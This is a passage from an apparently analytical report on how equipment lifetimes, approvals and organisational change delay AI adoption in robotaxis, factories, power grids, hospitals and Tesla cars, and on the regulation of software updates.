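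Waymo seems to have had more cars than it could fill in the summer of 2026. In California's figures, its mileage rose by 18 percent between the second and third quarters while its rides fell by 3 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been driving empty to prepare new areas, or that Waymo was still recovering from a pause of more than two months in freeway service. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, but a shortage of vehicles would not produce this pattern. September was a record month, with 1.53 million rides, 50 percent more than a year earlier.

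Permits can hold back expansion for months and then suddenly stop limiting it. In mid-August 2026 the California regulator approved a larger Waymo service area across the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Sacramento and San Diego. The area Waymo reports on grew from 1,796 census tracts in 5 counties to 6,298 tracts in 18. Waymo said it would expand gradually, and Hubbard treats the larger area more as a sign of what Waymo intends than as a measure of growth.

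After getting a permit, a company has to prepare new streets, which includes mapping them in detail, before it can offer the first ride. This evidently does not take long once the company has operations nearby. In October 2026, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That does not show how many months of preparation came before, and entering an unfamiliar city is presumably harder than extending a service at its edges.

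Reliability is probably a more lasting constraint. Waymo's remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. At that rate, a fleet of 20,000 cars driving as much as the Californian ones would need help about 16,000 times a day. The company can hire more people, but to run a fleet of millions cheaply, it would need cars that require help far less often per mile.

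Money also limits how fast robotaxis can spread. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, Hong reports. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October, so it can afford to keep growing for a while without profits, but it could not finance a fleet of millions that way.

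It would take about 6 million robotaxis to drive a tenth of all American miles, if each drove five times as far as an ordinary car. That is only about five months of American vehicle sales, so the slow turnover of private cars gives little protection here. But it is also some 300 times the fleet that Waymo plans for the end of 2027. If the fleet doubled every year after that, it would reach 6 million in early 2036. If Waymo somehow kept up its planned pace of fivefold growth every 14 months, it would get there in early 2032.

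If carmakers phase a feature into new private cars over ten years, it reaches a tenth of the stock after about six years, so robotaxis may not reach that level any faster. But the robotaxi delay is less dependable, because a company could get a better driving system, a new permit and a willing lender in the same year. The delay for private cars depends on 289 million cars wearing out, which no regulator or engineer can speed up.

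## How slowly does AI reach factories, power grids and hospitals?

Unlike a car, whose parts are mostly the same age, a factory, power grid or hospital contains equipment of many ages, and AI usually arrives through the newest part, the computers. An electronic controller from 2010 may run a metal press from the 1980s, on a schedule from software that the firm updated last week. Long-lived equipment therefore delays AI only if the AI has to run on it or act through it.

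The quoted service lives for this equipment are also less certain than those for cars. They are mostly rules of thumb for planning and accounting, whereas American car lifetimes come from registration records. Owners often keep machines longer than these estimates, as managers told Lempert and colleagues in interviews.

### Factories

Large machines such as presses often last several decades, and the older ones rarely contain anything that could run an AI model. A programmable logic controller usually controls their movements. This small, rugged computer reads the machine's sensors, applies a fixed list of rules and switches motors and valves on or off, many times a second. Firms commonly keep a controller for 15 to 20 years, partly because replacing it means stopping the production line and testing everything again.

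The more directly an AI system controls a machine, the more of this equipment it needs. A program that predicts when a bearing will fail can run on an office server, as long as it gets vibration readings. One that rejects faulty parts needs a camera and a way to push them aside. One that steers the machine itself needs a controller that can accept its commands quickly enough, and many old controllers can't. Old equipment therefore delays AI most from directly controlling machines, where a mistake is most likely to injure someone.

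Statistics on robots are better than those on most factory equipment. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that 5 million robots were operating in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots that year, equal to about 12 percent of the stock, compared with an equivalent figure of 5.5 percent for American cars.

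These numbers imply that about 190,000 robots retired during 2025, or 4 percent of the stock, and that two thirds of the new robots added to the stock instead of replacing old ones. But nobody counted the retirements; the International Federation of Robotics estimates the stock from suppliers' data, traditionally by assuming that a robot works for 12 years. Retirements look low partly because factories bought about a third as many robots 12 years ago as they do now.

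Because sales are so high relative to the stock, a new technology could spread through it quickly. If every robot installed from January 2026 carried the same AI system, and sales rose as the federation forecasts, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, the system would be in more than a tenth of the stock after one year and about 40 percent after four. A system installed in every new American car would be in only about a fifth of cars after four years. Old robots would disappear more slowly than the new system spread. If 4 percent of the stock kept retiring each year, around four fifths of today's robots would still be in use at the end of 2029.

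AI will spread more slowly than this, because a new industrial robot may not use any. Many still repeat movements that an engineer programmed. The federation says that AI, machine vision and better sensors have widened the range of jobs robots can do, and that easier programming has made them cheaper to install. It is a trade body with an interest in rising demand, and it gives no figure for how many robots use AI.

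Where new robots are installed affects who would see a fault first. Chinese factories installed 354,000 in 2025, which was 59 percent of the world total and about nine times as many as in the United States, the second largest market. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 percent of them. If AI-controlled robots spread in the same pattern, most early accidents would happen in China, and regulators elsewhere would be warned only if they heard about them. Installations fell that year by 19 percent in Japan and 8 percent in Germany, so the average age of robots is probably rising in those countries and falling in China.

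Much of the writing about AI in production comes from firms that sell it. Moffat (2026), in *The industrial world is running AI on the wrong clock*, claims that three quarters of companies remain stuck in pilots, or trials that have not yet become normal practice. Moffat runs IFS, which sells software to industrial firms, and wrote the article with a managing director of the World Economic Forum, whose report is the source of the figure. The figure is some evidence of what people in the business believe, but a poor measure of AI use in factories generally.

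If the claim is roughly right, old equipment is probably not the main obstacle for many of these companies, because a firm with a working pilot has at least one production line that can support the system. But its other lines might be older, and the figure doesn't show how often that is the obstacle. Moffat blames short planning cycles and the retirement of engineers who know why each machine fails, both of which are organisational problems.

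Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that much of what organisations know is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. AI developers may therefore have to repeat the same trial and error in each industry and, for complex tasks, in each firm. This slows adoption, but it may also weaken the warning from early failures. If each factory's system is adapted to its own habits, managers who hear of an accident elsewhere can easily conclude that it doesn't apply to them.

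### Power grids

Moffat gives a lifetime of 40 years for a power station and 50 for a grid. These are round numbers, but utilities commonly expect a large transformer to last 40 years or more. Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances or enter homes. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and in recent years buyers have often waited two years or more for delivery. If a use of AI required a new transformer, and each transformer lasted exactly 40 years, that use would take 20 years to reach half of all transformers.

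Hardly any use of AI requires a new grid transformer, which consists mainly of an iron core, copper windings and insulation. The program that decides which power stations supply the electricity runs on computers in a control room, and we can't infer the program's age from the transformer's.

The calculation behind these decisions, which engineers call dispatch, makes the separation clear. Every few minutes, a grid operator works out how much each power station should produce, typically by solving a problem of this form:

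minimise Σ cᵢgᵢ, subject to Σ gᵢ = D and |fₖ| ≤ Fₖ

Here gᵢ is the output of power station i, cᵢ is its cost per unit, and D is the total demand. The flow through each line or transformer k is fₖ, which depends on every power station's output, and Fₖ is the most that the line or transformer can safely carry. Real versions add the limits of each power station, transmission losses and some spare capacity.

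In this calculation, a transformer appears only as a limit, Fₖ. The operator could use an AI model's forecast of D, or let an AI system choose the outputs, without changing a transformer installed in 1975. If the system made bad choices, the transformer would carry the resulting power until it overheated or something disconnected it.

Power grids also have few control rooms, which weakens the argument that slow turnover gives warning, even if the control rooms' computers last 10 or 15 years. One operator may dispatch power for tens of millions of people, and when it changes its software, the whole region can switch at once. There is then no period when only a few customers depend on the new system, so the region's own experience can't provide the early warning that a slowly changing car fleet might. Other regions can learn from the first to change, if they wait.

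Operators can get some warning by running the new program beside the old one and comparing the results before they let the new one issue instructions. The length of this trial depends on the operator's caution and the rules for grid reliability, but an operator in a hurry could shorten it without replacing any equipment.

Protection relays are a better example of grid equipment that slows the spread of AI. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line and trips a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second of detecting a fault. In many older relays, a strong current moves a part that closes a contact, so these relays can't run an AI model. Digital relays contain a processor, but manufacturers design it for a limited set of fast, predictable calculations. Utilities often expect to keep digital relays for 15 to 20 years. An AI system that made protection decisions would probably need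 new relays at thousands of substations, and would spread roughly as fast as utilities replaced the old ones.

Until then, the existing relays limit the harm that bad dispatch software can do, because they disconnect an overloaded line regardless of what the control room orders. A large blackout is still possible, since each disconnection pushes power onto other lines, which may then overload and disconnect too.

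Electricity meters also stay in place for 15 years or more, but they mainly supply data, so a new AI model can forecast demand using readings from ten-year-old meters. Forecasting is an obvious early use of AI in grids because operators already did it by computer and a person can check the forecast against actual demand the next day. Moffat says countries should plan for a grid "designed for AI from day one" but doesn't estimate how many grids use AI now.

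### Hospitals

Hospitals often plan to replace scanners, bedside monitors and drug infusion pumps after roughly ten years. Hospitals with little money may keep them much longer. Keeping an old scanner delays a hospital's use of the AI built into new ones, but the old scanner can still send its images to a separate AI program. Other AI programs need only the patient's electronic record.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed all 1,614 entries up to June 2026. The FDA authorised 18 devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Alshahrani estimates average growth of 35 percent a year, or a doubling about every 2.3 years. The FDA authorised another 181 devices in the first half of 2026.

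Some of these entries are new versions of the same product. Alshahrani counts 1,195 distinct devices, and the company Aidoc has 35 entries under only six product names. The list is also incomplete, because the FDA compiles it mainly by searching its documents for AI-related terms.

The FDA's product codes allow a rough estimate of how many entries are software only, which the list doesn't show directly. Codes for ultrasound machines, scanners and other imaging equipment account for 399 entries, or 25 percent. Two codes that clearly describe software, one for processing images and one for alerting doctors to urgent ones, account for 391, or 24 percent. Another 161 entries are image processing systems, which are presumably mostly software too. The rest include surgical navigation systems, home sleep tests and programs that analyse heart signals. Software-only products therefore make up at least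 about a quarter of the list, probably a third or more, and at most around three quarters.

Even the lowest of these figures is far above the share of standalone software among medical devices in general. *Two decades of growth and trends in the FDA authorization* covers 47,712 devices that the FDA authorised between 2005 and 2024, excluding those that needed its strictest form of approval. Only 1.9 percent were standalone software, while 26.1 percent had software inside a device. AI is therefore much more likely than medical software in general to come without a machine.

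AI inside a scanner typically reduces noise, reconstructs the image or helps position the patient. Seven large manufacturers hold 72 percent of the imaging equipment entries. A hospital may acquire this AI simply because its old scanner broke. Alshahrani suggests that staff may be less aware of it than of a separate program, although nobody has studied this directly. If so, early use would provide less warning than it could, because people are unlikely to report an AI fault in a machine they don't know contains AI.

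Authorisation also doesn't show that hospitals use a device. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports a 2024 survey of 2,174 American hospitals, in which 31.5 percent had generative AI in their electronic records system and another 24.7 percent planned to adopt it within a year. Predictive AI, which estimates risks such as a patient deteriorating, was used by 71 percent, up from 66 percent in 2023.

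Among hospitals that belonged to a larger group, 86 percent used predictive AI, compared with 37 percent of independent hospitals. The share was 90 percent among customers of the largest health records company and 50 percent among other hospitals. The age of scanners and pumps can't easily explain these gaps, because this kind of AI runs within the records system. Differences in money, technical staff and software supplier are more likely reasons.

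The rules for generative AI in hospitals depend on what it is used for. Mesko reports in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI. Hospitals were already using generative AI two years earlier, which was possible because tasks such as drafting administrative messages generally fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. In a discussion paper published in August, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess and monitor generative AI that does count as a medical device.

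Approval can delay AI even at a hospital that already has the equipment it needs. In September 2026, the FDA refused to relax its review of four kinds of radiology software, according to the Taiwanese news report *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026). Harrison.ai, an Australian company, had asked for a partial exemption for manufacturers that already had a related product on the market. In return, they would have had to monitor their software after sale, publish information about it and provide training. The FDA replied that neither the company nor the public comments had shown the review to be unnecessary.

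This review, known as 510(k), requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. About 96 percent of the entries on the AI list went through it. The first device of a new type usually must take another route, but later ones can use it for comparison. In 2018 the FDA authorised software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery, and it has since granted 85 more clearances under the same product code. Review may therefore delay the first product of a kind much more than its successors.

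Time spent in regulatory review doesn't necessarily produce evidence about harm. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated only three of more than 1,300 cleared AI devices for their effect on patient outcomes. Tests of whether a device gives correct results are more common. Alshahrani cites a study that found clinical performance tests for 505 of 903 devices. But a program can read an image correctly and still lead to worse treatment, for example if doctors rely on it and stop looking for what it misses.

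### Epic's sepsis tool

Epic, a health records company, released a sepsis tool in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals began using it without having to wait for new equipment. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality.

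The first version used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to turn a patient's data into a risk score between 0 and 100. One measure of such a score's accuracy is the probability that a random patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a random patient who doesn't. A perfect tool would get 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Epic reported between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three outside studies with a total of 922,754 cases and finds 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across hospitals, so at worst the tool did slightly worse than chance.

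*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* summarises research on admitted patients in which the tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases. A case counts as missed if the tool raised no alert in time. Doctors may still have recognised the illness themselves, so that figure doesn't measure how many patients were harmed. At the standard alert threshold, 88 of every 100 patients the tool flagged did not have sepsis.

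Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, and each hospital system can train it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92 on the measure described above, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

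The new version of the sepsis tool still produced many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, although this was roughly twice the old version's rate. The threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another's settings.

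The tests also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the score for them. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If we count them as missed, the share of sepsis cases the tool detects falls from 60 percent to 54 percent at the site where they made up 10 percent of cases, and to 42 percent at the site where they made up 30 percent.

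According to Epic's figures, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, almost three years after it came out, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues don't explain why so many hadn't switched, but local training, testing and new procedures for handling alerts all take staff time.

The old tool's weaknesses became public only after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. If it had been built into a new type of bedside monitor that hospitals bought over ten years, outside researchers might have discovered them while most patients were still on older monitors. But the hospitals that bought the monitors early might have been stuck with the faulty tool for longer.

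### Dividing the delay

The lag in each sector depends on equipment life, approval and organisational change, but these delays can overlap. Suppose a regulator needs two years to approve an AI system, the machine it would run on has eight years of service left, and staff need three years to prepare. If each step can begin only when the previous one ends, the system arrives after 13 years. If they all run at the same time, it arrives after eight, and faster approval would make no difference. The arrival date alone therefore doesn't show how much of the delay each cause produced.

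The table gives rough judgements, not measurements, of which causes are likely to be important for each use.

| Use of AI | Equipment life | Approval | Organisational change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory planning and maintenance forecasts | Little | Little | Most of the delay |
| Direct control of factory machines | Much, where controllers are old | Some, through safety rules | Much |
| Grid forecasting and dispatch | Little | Some, through reliability rules | Most of the delay |
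| Decisions inside protection relays | Probably most | Some | Some |
| AI inside hospital scanners | Up to one service life | Some | Probably little |
| Separate software that reads scans | Little | Much for the first of a type | Some |
| Sepsis prediction from patient records | None | Unclear | Probably most |

For factories, the claim about stalled pilots is the weakest basis for estimating how much each cause contributes to the delay, because a pilot can stall for several reasons at once. A manager may not extend a pilot to other production lines because those lines have old controllers, the staff don't trust the AI, or the savings are too small to justify new controllers. The last reason involves both equipment and money, and it could change quickly if AI became more useful. Comparing new and old factories in the same firm would help separate these causes. If AI spread just as slowly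 in factories that opened with modern equipment, old equipment would be a poor explanation for the delay.

It is easier to separate the delay caused by old equipment from the delay caused by caution in grid dispatch than in relays. Dispatch software doesn't depend on the age of the transformers, so old transformers can't be what delays AI there. But utilities might keep AI out of relays even if they could replace every relay tomorrow, since a wrong decision takes effect before a person can intervene. As long as most relays are too old to run AI, we can't observe how much of the delay is due to this caution.

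Hospitals offer the best evidence because some of their AI needs new machines and some doesn't. The slow move to Epic's second version shows that organisations can take years to change software even when they don't need new equipment. The gap between hospital groups and independent hospitals also suggests that organisational factors slow adoption, although groups may also have more money for new equipment. Scanners are harder to interpret because the purchase date alone doesn't show whether waiting for a new scanner delayed preparation for AI or lack of interest in AI delayed the purchase. A hospital that expects to replace its scanner in four years has little reason to prepare for built-in AI now, and one that sees no use for the AI has less reason to replace its scanner early.

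## When can AI change old equipment without replacing it?

Many machines built without AI can later be run with its help. The maker can send new software to some of them, owners can fit extra parts to others, and people can follow an AI system's advice while using an unmodified machine. The estimates of delay so far mostly assume that a machine built without AI stays without it. Where any of these methods works, the age of the equipment is a poor guide to how soon AI will arrive.

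### Over-the-air updates

An over-the-air update can add a new ability only if the maker sold the equipment with sensors and computing power to spare. Tesla is the best-documented case. Since 2019 it has sold cars with cameras and a custom AI computer, but it didn't have software that made full use of them until years later. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes on ordinary streets, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible.

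In early 2024, Tesla switched on version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) in every North American car with a suitable computer. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said this was around 1.8 million cars and that about half of the owners were using it so far (Rev transcript, *Tesla Q1 2024 Earnings Conference Call*, 2024). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that about 3.2 million American Teslas had FSD by March 2026. That is 1.1 percent of American cars and light trucks, but about 800 times the size of Waymo's fleet.

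The best figures on how quickly a software update reaches existing cars come from a recall of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part, and Tesla agreed to add warnings and checks. It began sending the new software on 12 December 2023, according to HotHardware's *Autopilot Misuse Results In 'Safety Recall' For Over 2 Million Tesla EVs*. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) covers 2,031,220 cars, of which 90 percent had the update by the end of March 2024 and 98 percent by the end of September. At the end of 2025, fewer than 24,000 still lacked it.

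Repairs that need a workshop take longer than software updates. In 2023, Tesla recalled 15,869 cars because a seat belt might come loose from its anchor. Nine and a half months after it began notifying owners, it had dealt with 74 percent of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V488* (2025), compared with 98 percent for the Autopilot update over the same period. Replacing the cars takes longer still. In the stock model, a part that came only in new cars would take 16 years to reach 90 percent of the fleet if every car lasted 18 years, and 42 years if cars were replaced at a constant yearly rate regardless of age.

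Tesla also revises its software often. It was sending version 14.3 of FSD to cars by April 2026 and version 14.3.13 on 24 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026). If Tesla released every version in between, it issued a revision about every two weeks.

These releases happen in stages. On the 2024 investor call, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that engineers first test each new version on millions of recorded driving clips. It then goes to test drivers in several cities, then to about 2,000 employees, and finally to customers, while Tesla monitors critical events across the fleet. So for a period a few cars have the new software and most don't, which is what makes slow turnover useful. But that period probably lasts days or weeks, and Tesla decides how long.

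A car that can run self-driving software may still not use it. 刘 (2026) reported in *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software had 1.74 million paying users worldwide at the end of September 2026, 67 percent more than a year earlier. That number equals about 17 percent of all the cars Tesla has ever delivered. Many more cars could run some version of FSD, so hardware can't explain most of the gap. Price and permission also matter, and the price barrier may be weakening. In the third quarter, more than 75 percent of Tesla's new cars in North America came with FSD, up almost 20 percentage points from the second quarter.

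### When the computer is too old

The computer in a car eventually limits what updates can add. Musk had assured owners that every Tesla built since 2019 had the hardware it would need to drive itself. In April 2026 he told investors that cars built before 2024 did not have enough memory to do so, according to Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026). This affects an estimated 3.5 million cars, or 40 percent of all Teslas on the road. Most of them have at least a decade of service left.

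The constraint is how fast the computer can read its memory. 刘 (2026), in *数百万辆特斯拉HW3也可以用上FSD V14了，中国车型是否同步升级？*, gives the rate as about 48 gigabytes a second for the older computer, Hardware 3, and 384 for its successor, Hardware 4. A driving model has to go through its parameters for each new set of camera images. If it read all of them from memory 20 times a second, for example, it could be no larger than 2.4 gigabytes on the old computer and 19.2 on the new one.

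Tesla responded with distillation, training a small model to imitate the decisions of a large one. It released the result, FSD v14 Lite, to early testers on 29 June 2026, after Hardware 3 cars had gone 16 months without a major new version. Tesla then opened it to other American owners of its two best-selling models, and in July to owners in South Korea. Owners of the larger Model S and Model X were still waiting in early September, according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认：HW3版Model S/X即将迎来FSD V14 Lite* (2026). Küstür's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite eski araçları zorluyor* (2026) reports that some owners who got the update complained of overheating and failed computers, though complaints don't show how common the fault is.

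Even the smaller model requires a driver who watches the road. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that Tesla says software that can drive unsupervised will arrive around the second quarter of 2027 for cars with the newer computer. If 3.5 million cars are 40 percent of the Teslas on the road, at most about 5 million others could receive it, which is 250 times the fleet Waymo plans for the end of 2027. Tesla's record on such promises is poor, and the newer computer may also be too small. But the possibility deserves more weight than Tesla's current number of driverless cars suggests, because it would not require building any more cars.

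### Retrofits

Owners can also add the missing hardware. The American company comma.ai sells a small computer with cameras that drivers stick to the windscreen and plug into the car's driver-assistance wiring. Its software can steer and control the speed of about 300 car models, because those cars were built with steering and brakes that respond to electronic commands. On a car without them, the device couldn't control anything unless someone also installed motors.

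Replacing a built-in computer is harder. Tesla promised some Chinese owners a free replacement in 2020, after it delivered cars with an older computer than their paperwork listed, but the upgrade that Hardware 3 cars need now involves the cameras and wiring as well as the computer. Axios reports an analyst's estimate of $3,000 to $5,000 per car. If the work took a technician one full day, upgrading 3.5 million cars would keep about 14,000 technicians busy for a year. In October 2026, Tesla still had no public plan for the upgrade. Shareholders had ranked a question about it fifth for that month's investor call, but Lambert notes that Tesla skipped it and answered several lower-ranked questions.

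The evidence for industrial machinery is thinner. Industrial Distribution's *Smarter, Not Newer* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that firms can fit cameras and AI processors to forklifts, loaders and cranes in under an hour and later retrain the same system for other jobs, but it gives no measured examples. Most of the uses it describes, such as spotting pedestrians and watching blind spots, leave the operator in control. Adding a warning system to an old forklift in an hour is plausible, but making the forklift drive itself could also require motors, brakes and testing, and an owner facing those costs may well prefer to buy a new one.

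A retrofit therefore doesn't have to wait for the machine's heavy parts to wear out, much as the mill owners in Taftville bypassed their steam engines, but it still has to be installed. Its speed depends on how many technicians are available and how long an owner can spare the machine. For a factory press that earns money every hour, downtime may well matter more than the supply of technicians.

### AI advice above old equipment

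AI that only advises a machine's operator doesn't have to be installed on the machine. Hospitals are the clearest example. In the survey reported by Becker's Hospital Review, nearly a third of American hospitals had generative AI in their records systems in 2024, about two years after the first mass-market product. If generative AI had come only in new scanners, and hospitals replaced a tenth of their scanners each year, it would have reached at most 20 percent of scanners in that time.

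The comparison slightly overstates the software's advantage, because the survey counts a hospital as soon as it has the AI anywhere in its records system, while the scanner figure counts individual machines. A hospital with ten scanners might buy one every year, so most large hospitals would have had at least one AI scanner within two years. Even then, eight of the ten scanners would still be old, whereas the records software can reach every ward once it is installed.

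AI can go from advising operators to controlling equipment, as it did in Google's data centres. In 2016 Google used an AI system from its DeepMind laboratory to recommend settings for the cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. Two years later it let a newer system apply the settings itself, with operators supervising. The pumps and chillers did not have to change, because computers already controlled them. A grid operator could take the same step with its dispatch software.

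Advice only helps, though, when a person has time to consider it. A grid operator has time to weigh a recommendation about dispatch, but not one about whether a protection relay should trip. For tasks that fast, AI has to be inside the equipment or able to command it, so the age of the equipment matters again.

When AI gives advice and a human makes the final decision, safety depends on how often that person checks the advice. If a nurse accepts 95 out of 100 recommended doses without examining them, the AI has in effect set 95 doses, however old the pump is. Epic's sepsis tool had the opposite problem, with so many false alarms that staff had good reason to ignore it. In both cases the hospital would have no AI-controlled machines, so anyone who measured exposure by counting them would miss the risk.

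### People and robots that follow instructions

An AI system that tells people what to do can use almost any tool they can. Uber is a useful precedent, although its early software contained little that anyone would now call AI. From 2010 it told drivers whom to pick up and where to go, and the drivers used their own cars and phones. Uber had given a billion rides by the end of 2015. Waymo, which needs specially equipped cars, gave 15 million rides in 2025. Uber also faced fewer technical and safety hurdles, so equipment explains only part of the difference.

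People are slower than machines and have to learn unfamiliar work, but they can catch some obvious mistakes in their instructions. For example, a driver who sees that a bridge is closed can ignore an instruction to cross it. People are much less likely to catch bad instructions that look reasonable to them, or a harmful job split among several people who each see only a small part.

General-purpose robots might one day do the same work with the same tools. A humanoid robot that could drive an old forklift would save the owner from replacing it, but somebody would still have to build the robot. In April 2024 Musk guessed that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would do useful factory work by the end of that year and might be on sale by the end of 2025. In July 2026 Tesla was still installing the first production lines and intended to use the first robots to collect training data, according to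 Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). By October it had begun making robots at Fremont to the standard it wants for mass production. For the next few years, AI is likely to use old tools more through the people already working in factories and hospitals than through robots.

### A test for how much delay is left

Four questions give a first idea of how quickly AI could take over a particular system:

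1. Is it connected to a network?
2. Can somebody change its software remotely?
3. Does that software control movement, power or dosage?
4. Who has to approve a change?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, someone has to visit the machine, and the delay depends on how quickly it can be retrofitted or replaced. If the software can be changed but controls nothing physical, AI can be added quickly as an adviser, and the people who act on its advice become the main safeguard. If the first three answers are all yes, there is very little physical delay, and the timing depends almost entirely on who approves the change. Even then, the computer may not be powerful enough, as was the case in some older Teslas.

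| System | Connected | Remote software changes | Controls movement, power or dosage | Who approves a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Tesla in the United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tesla |
| New Tesla in the European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tesla, and an authority if the change affects the car's approval |
| Twenty-year-old pickup | No | No | Engine only | Not relevant |
| Grid dispatch software | Yes | Usually | Yes, through power stations | The grid operator, within reliability rules |
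| Hospital drug pump | Often | Sometimes | Yes | The manufacturer, and the FDA for significant changes |
| Chatbot on an office computer | Yes | Yes | Only if someone acts on its advice | The AI company |

A long delay can also give no warning when hardware is installed before its software is ready. Suppose every new American car from today had the hardware to drive itself, but no carmaker had suitable software for another ten years. With constant yearly replacement, 42 percent of cars would have the hardware by then, but none would be driving themselves. If carmakers then sent out the software as fast as Tesla sent its Autopilot update, 38 percent of all cars would have the software within four months.

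The share of machines that could run an AI system is therefore often more informative than the share that do. Fleet studies that count installed features, like those of the Highway Loss Data Institute, can entirely miss machines that could run such a system but don't yet.

### Rules on vehicle updates

When an update needs no new equipment, the main remaining delay is getting it approved. The most widely used rule for cars is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156*, which came into force in January 2021 and applies in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere. It covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and agricultural vehicles whose software can be updated.

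The regulation first requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing updates, which authorities must recertify after three years, according to Macnica, a Japanese electronics distributor. The manufacturer must also protect updates from tampering and give approved software an identification number that inspectors can read from the vehicle. Then, for each update, it must work out whether the change affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval, the official confirmation that a model meets the rules. If it does, the authority has to approve the change before the manufacturer sends it. Otherwise, the manufacturer can send it without prior approval.

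Manufacturers can therefore release a new entertainment menu and many bug fixes without further approval, but a change to approved steering or braking behaviour should require it. The weak point is that the manufacturer first judges which kind of change it is making. The regulation was also never meant to keep new abilities out of old cars. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, noted in a presentation on the regulation's aims that manufacturers wanted to add driver assistance to cars already on the road, and described the goal as keeping updated cars within their approval.

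Tesla's progress in Europe illustrates the delay that approval can cause. By July 2026, FSD was allowed in the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium. By October it was allowed in nine EU countries, where it had more than 100,000 users. Drivers in the other 18 had to wait, even if they owned an identical car.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need approval before sending out an update. The government can investigate afterwards, but this is hard if it doesn't know what is installed. NHTSA has been examining nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's FSD may have failed to detect that glare, fog or dust was obscuring its cameras' view. Tesla began work on an improved detection system in June 2024 and told the agency that the system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when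 Tesla had sent out the improvement or which cars had it. It asked again in July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), for the hardware and software versions involved.

Regulation No. 156 should prevent that gap, because it requires manufacturers to be able to prove at any time which software runs on which vehicle type (itemis, *UNECE R156*). There is little sign of an American equivalent. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that the American regulator spent the first half of 2026 removing old vehicle rules and had not yet answered the accident investigators' request for safety standards on driver assistance.

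Recall law does not fill the gap either. A maker that uses an update to fix a safety defect has to file a recall, but a car with the latest software can still have the defect. After Tesla's Autopilot recall, NHTSA found that crashes continued and that part of the fix was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. It also questioned why Tesla had left other, apparently related updates out of the recall.

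China controls updates more closely. Since 2022 carmakers have had to register over-the-air updates with the industry ministry, and in February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator tightened the rules. Carmakers can release an update once they have registered it if it doesn't change the car's approved technical parameters. If it changes parameters related to matters such as safety or emissions, they first need supporting tests and, where the approval itself changes, a new approval decision. Automated driving that lets the driver stop watching the road needs the ministry's permission. If an update repairs a defect, the carmaker must also file a recall plan.

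Tesla's finance chief hoped for full Chinese approval of FSD in the third quarter of 2026, but in October Musk was still seeking wider permission. Owners in China with the older computer, Hardware 3, face a separate obstacle, because in July Tesla supported its driver assistance there only on some cars with the newer computer. By 刘's rough estimate, China has almost 30% of the world's Hardware 3 cars, so approval alone would leave close to a million of them unchanged.

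### Planned changes to medical AI

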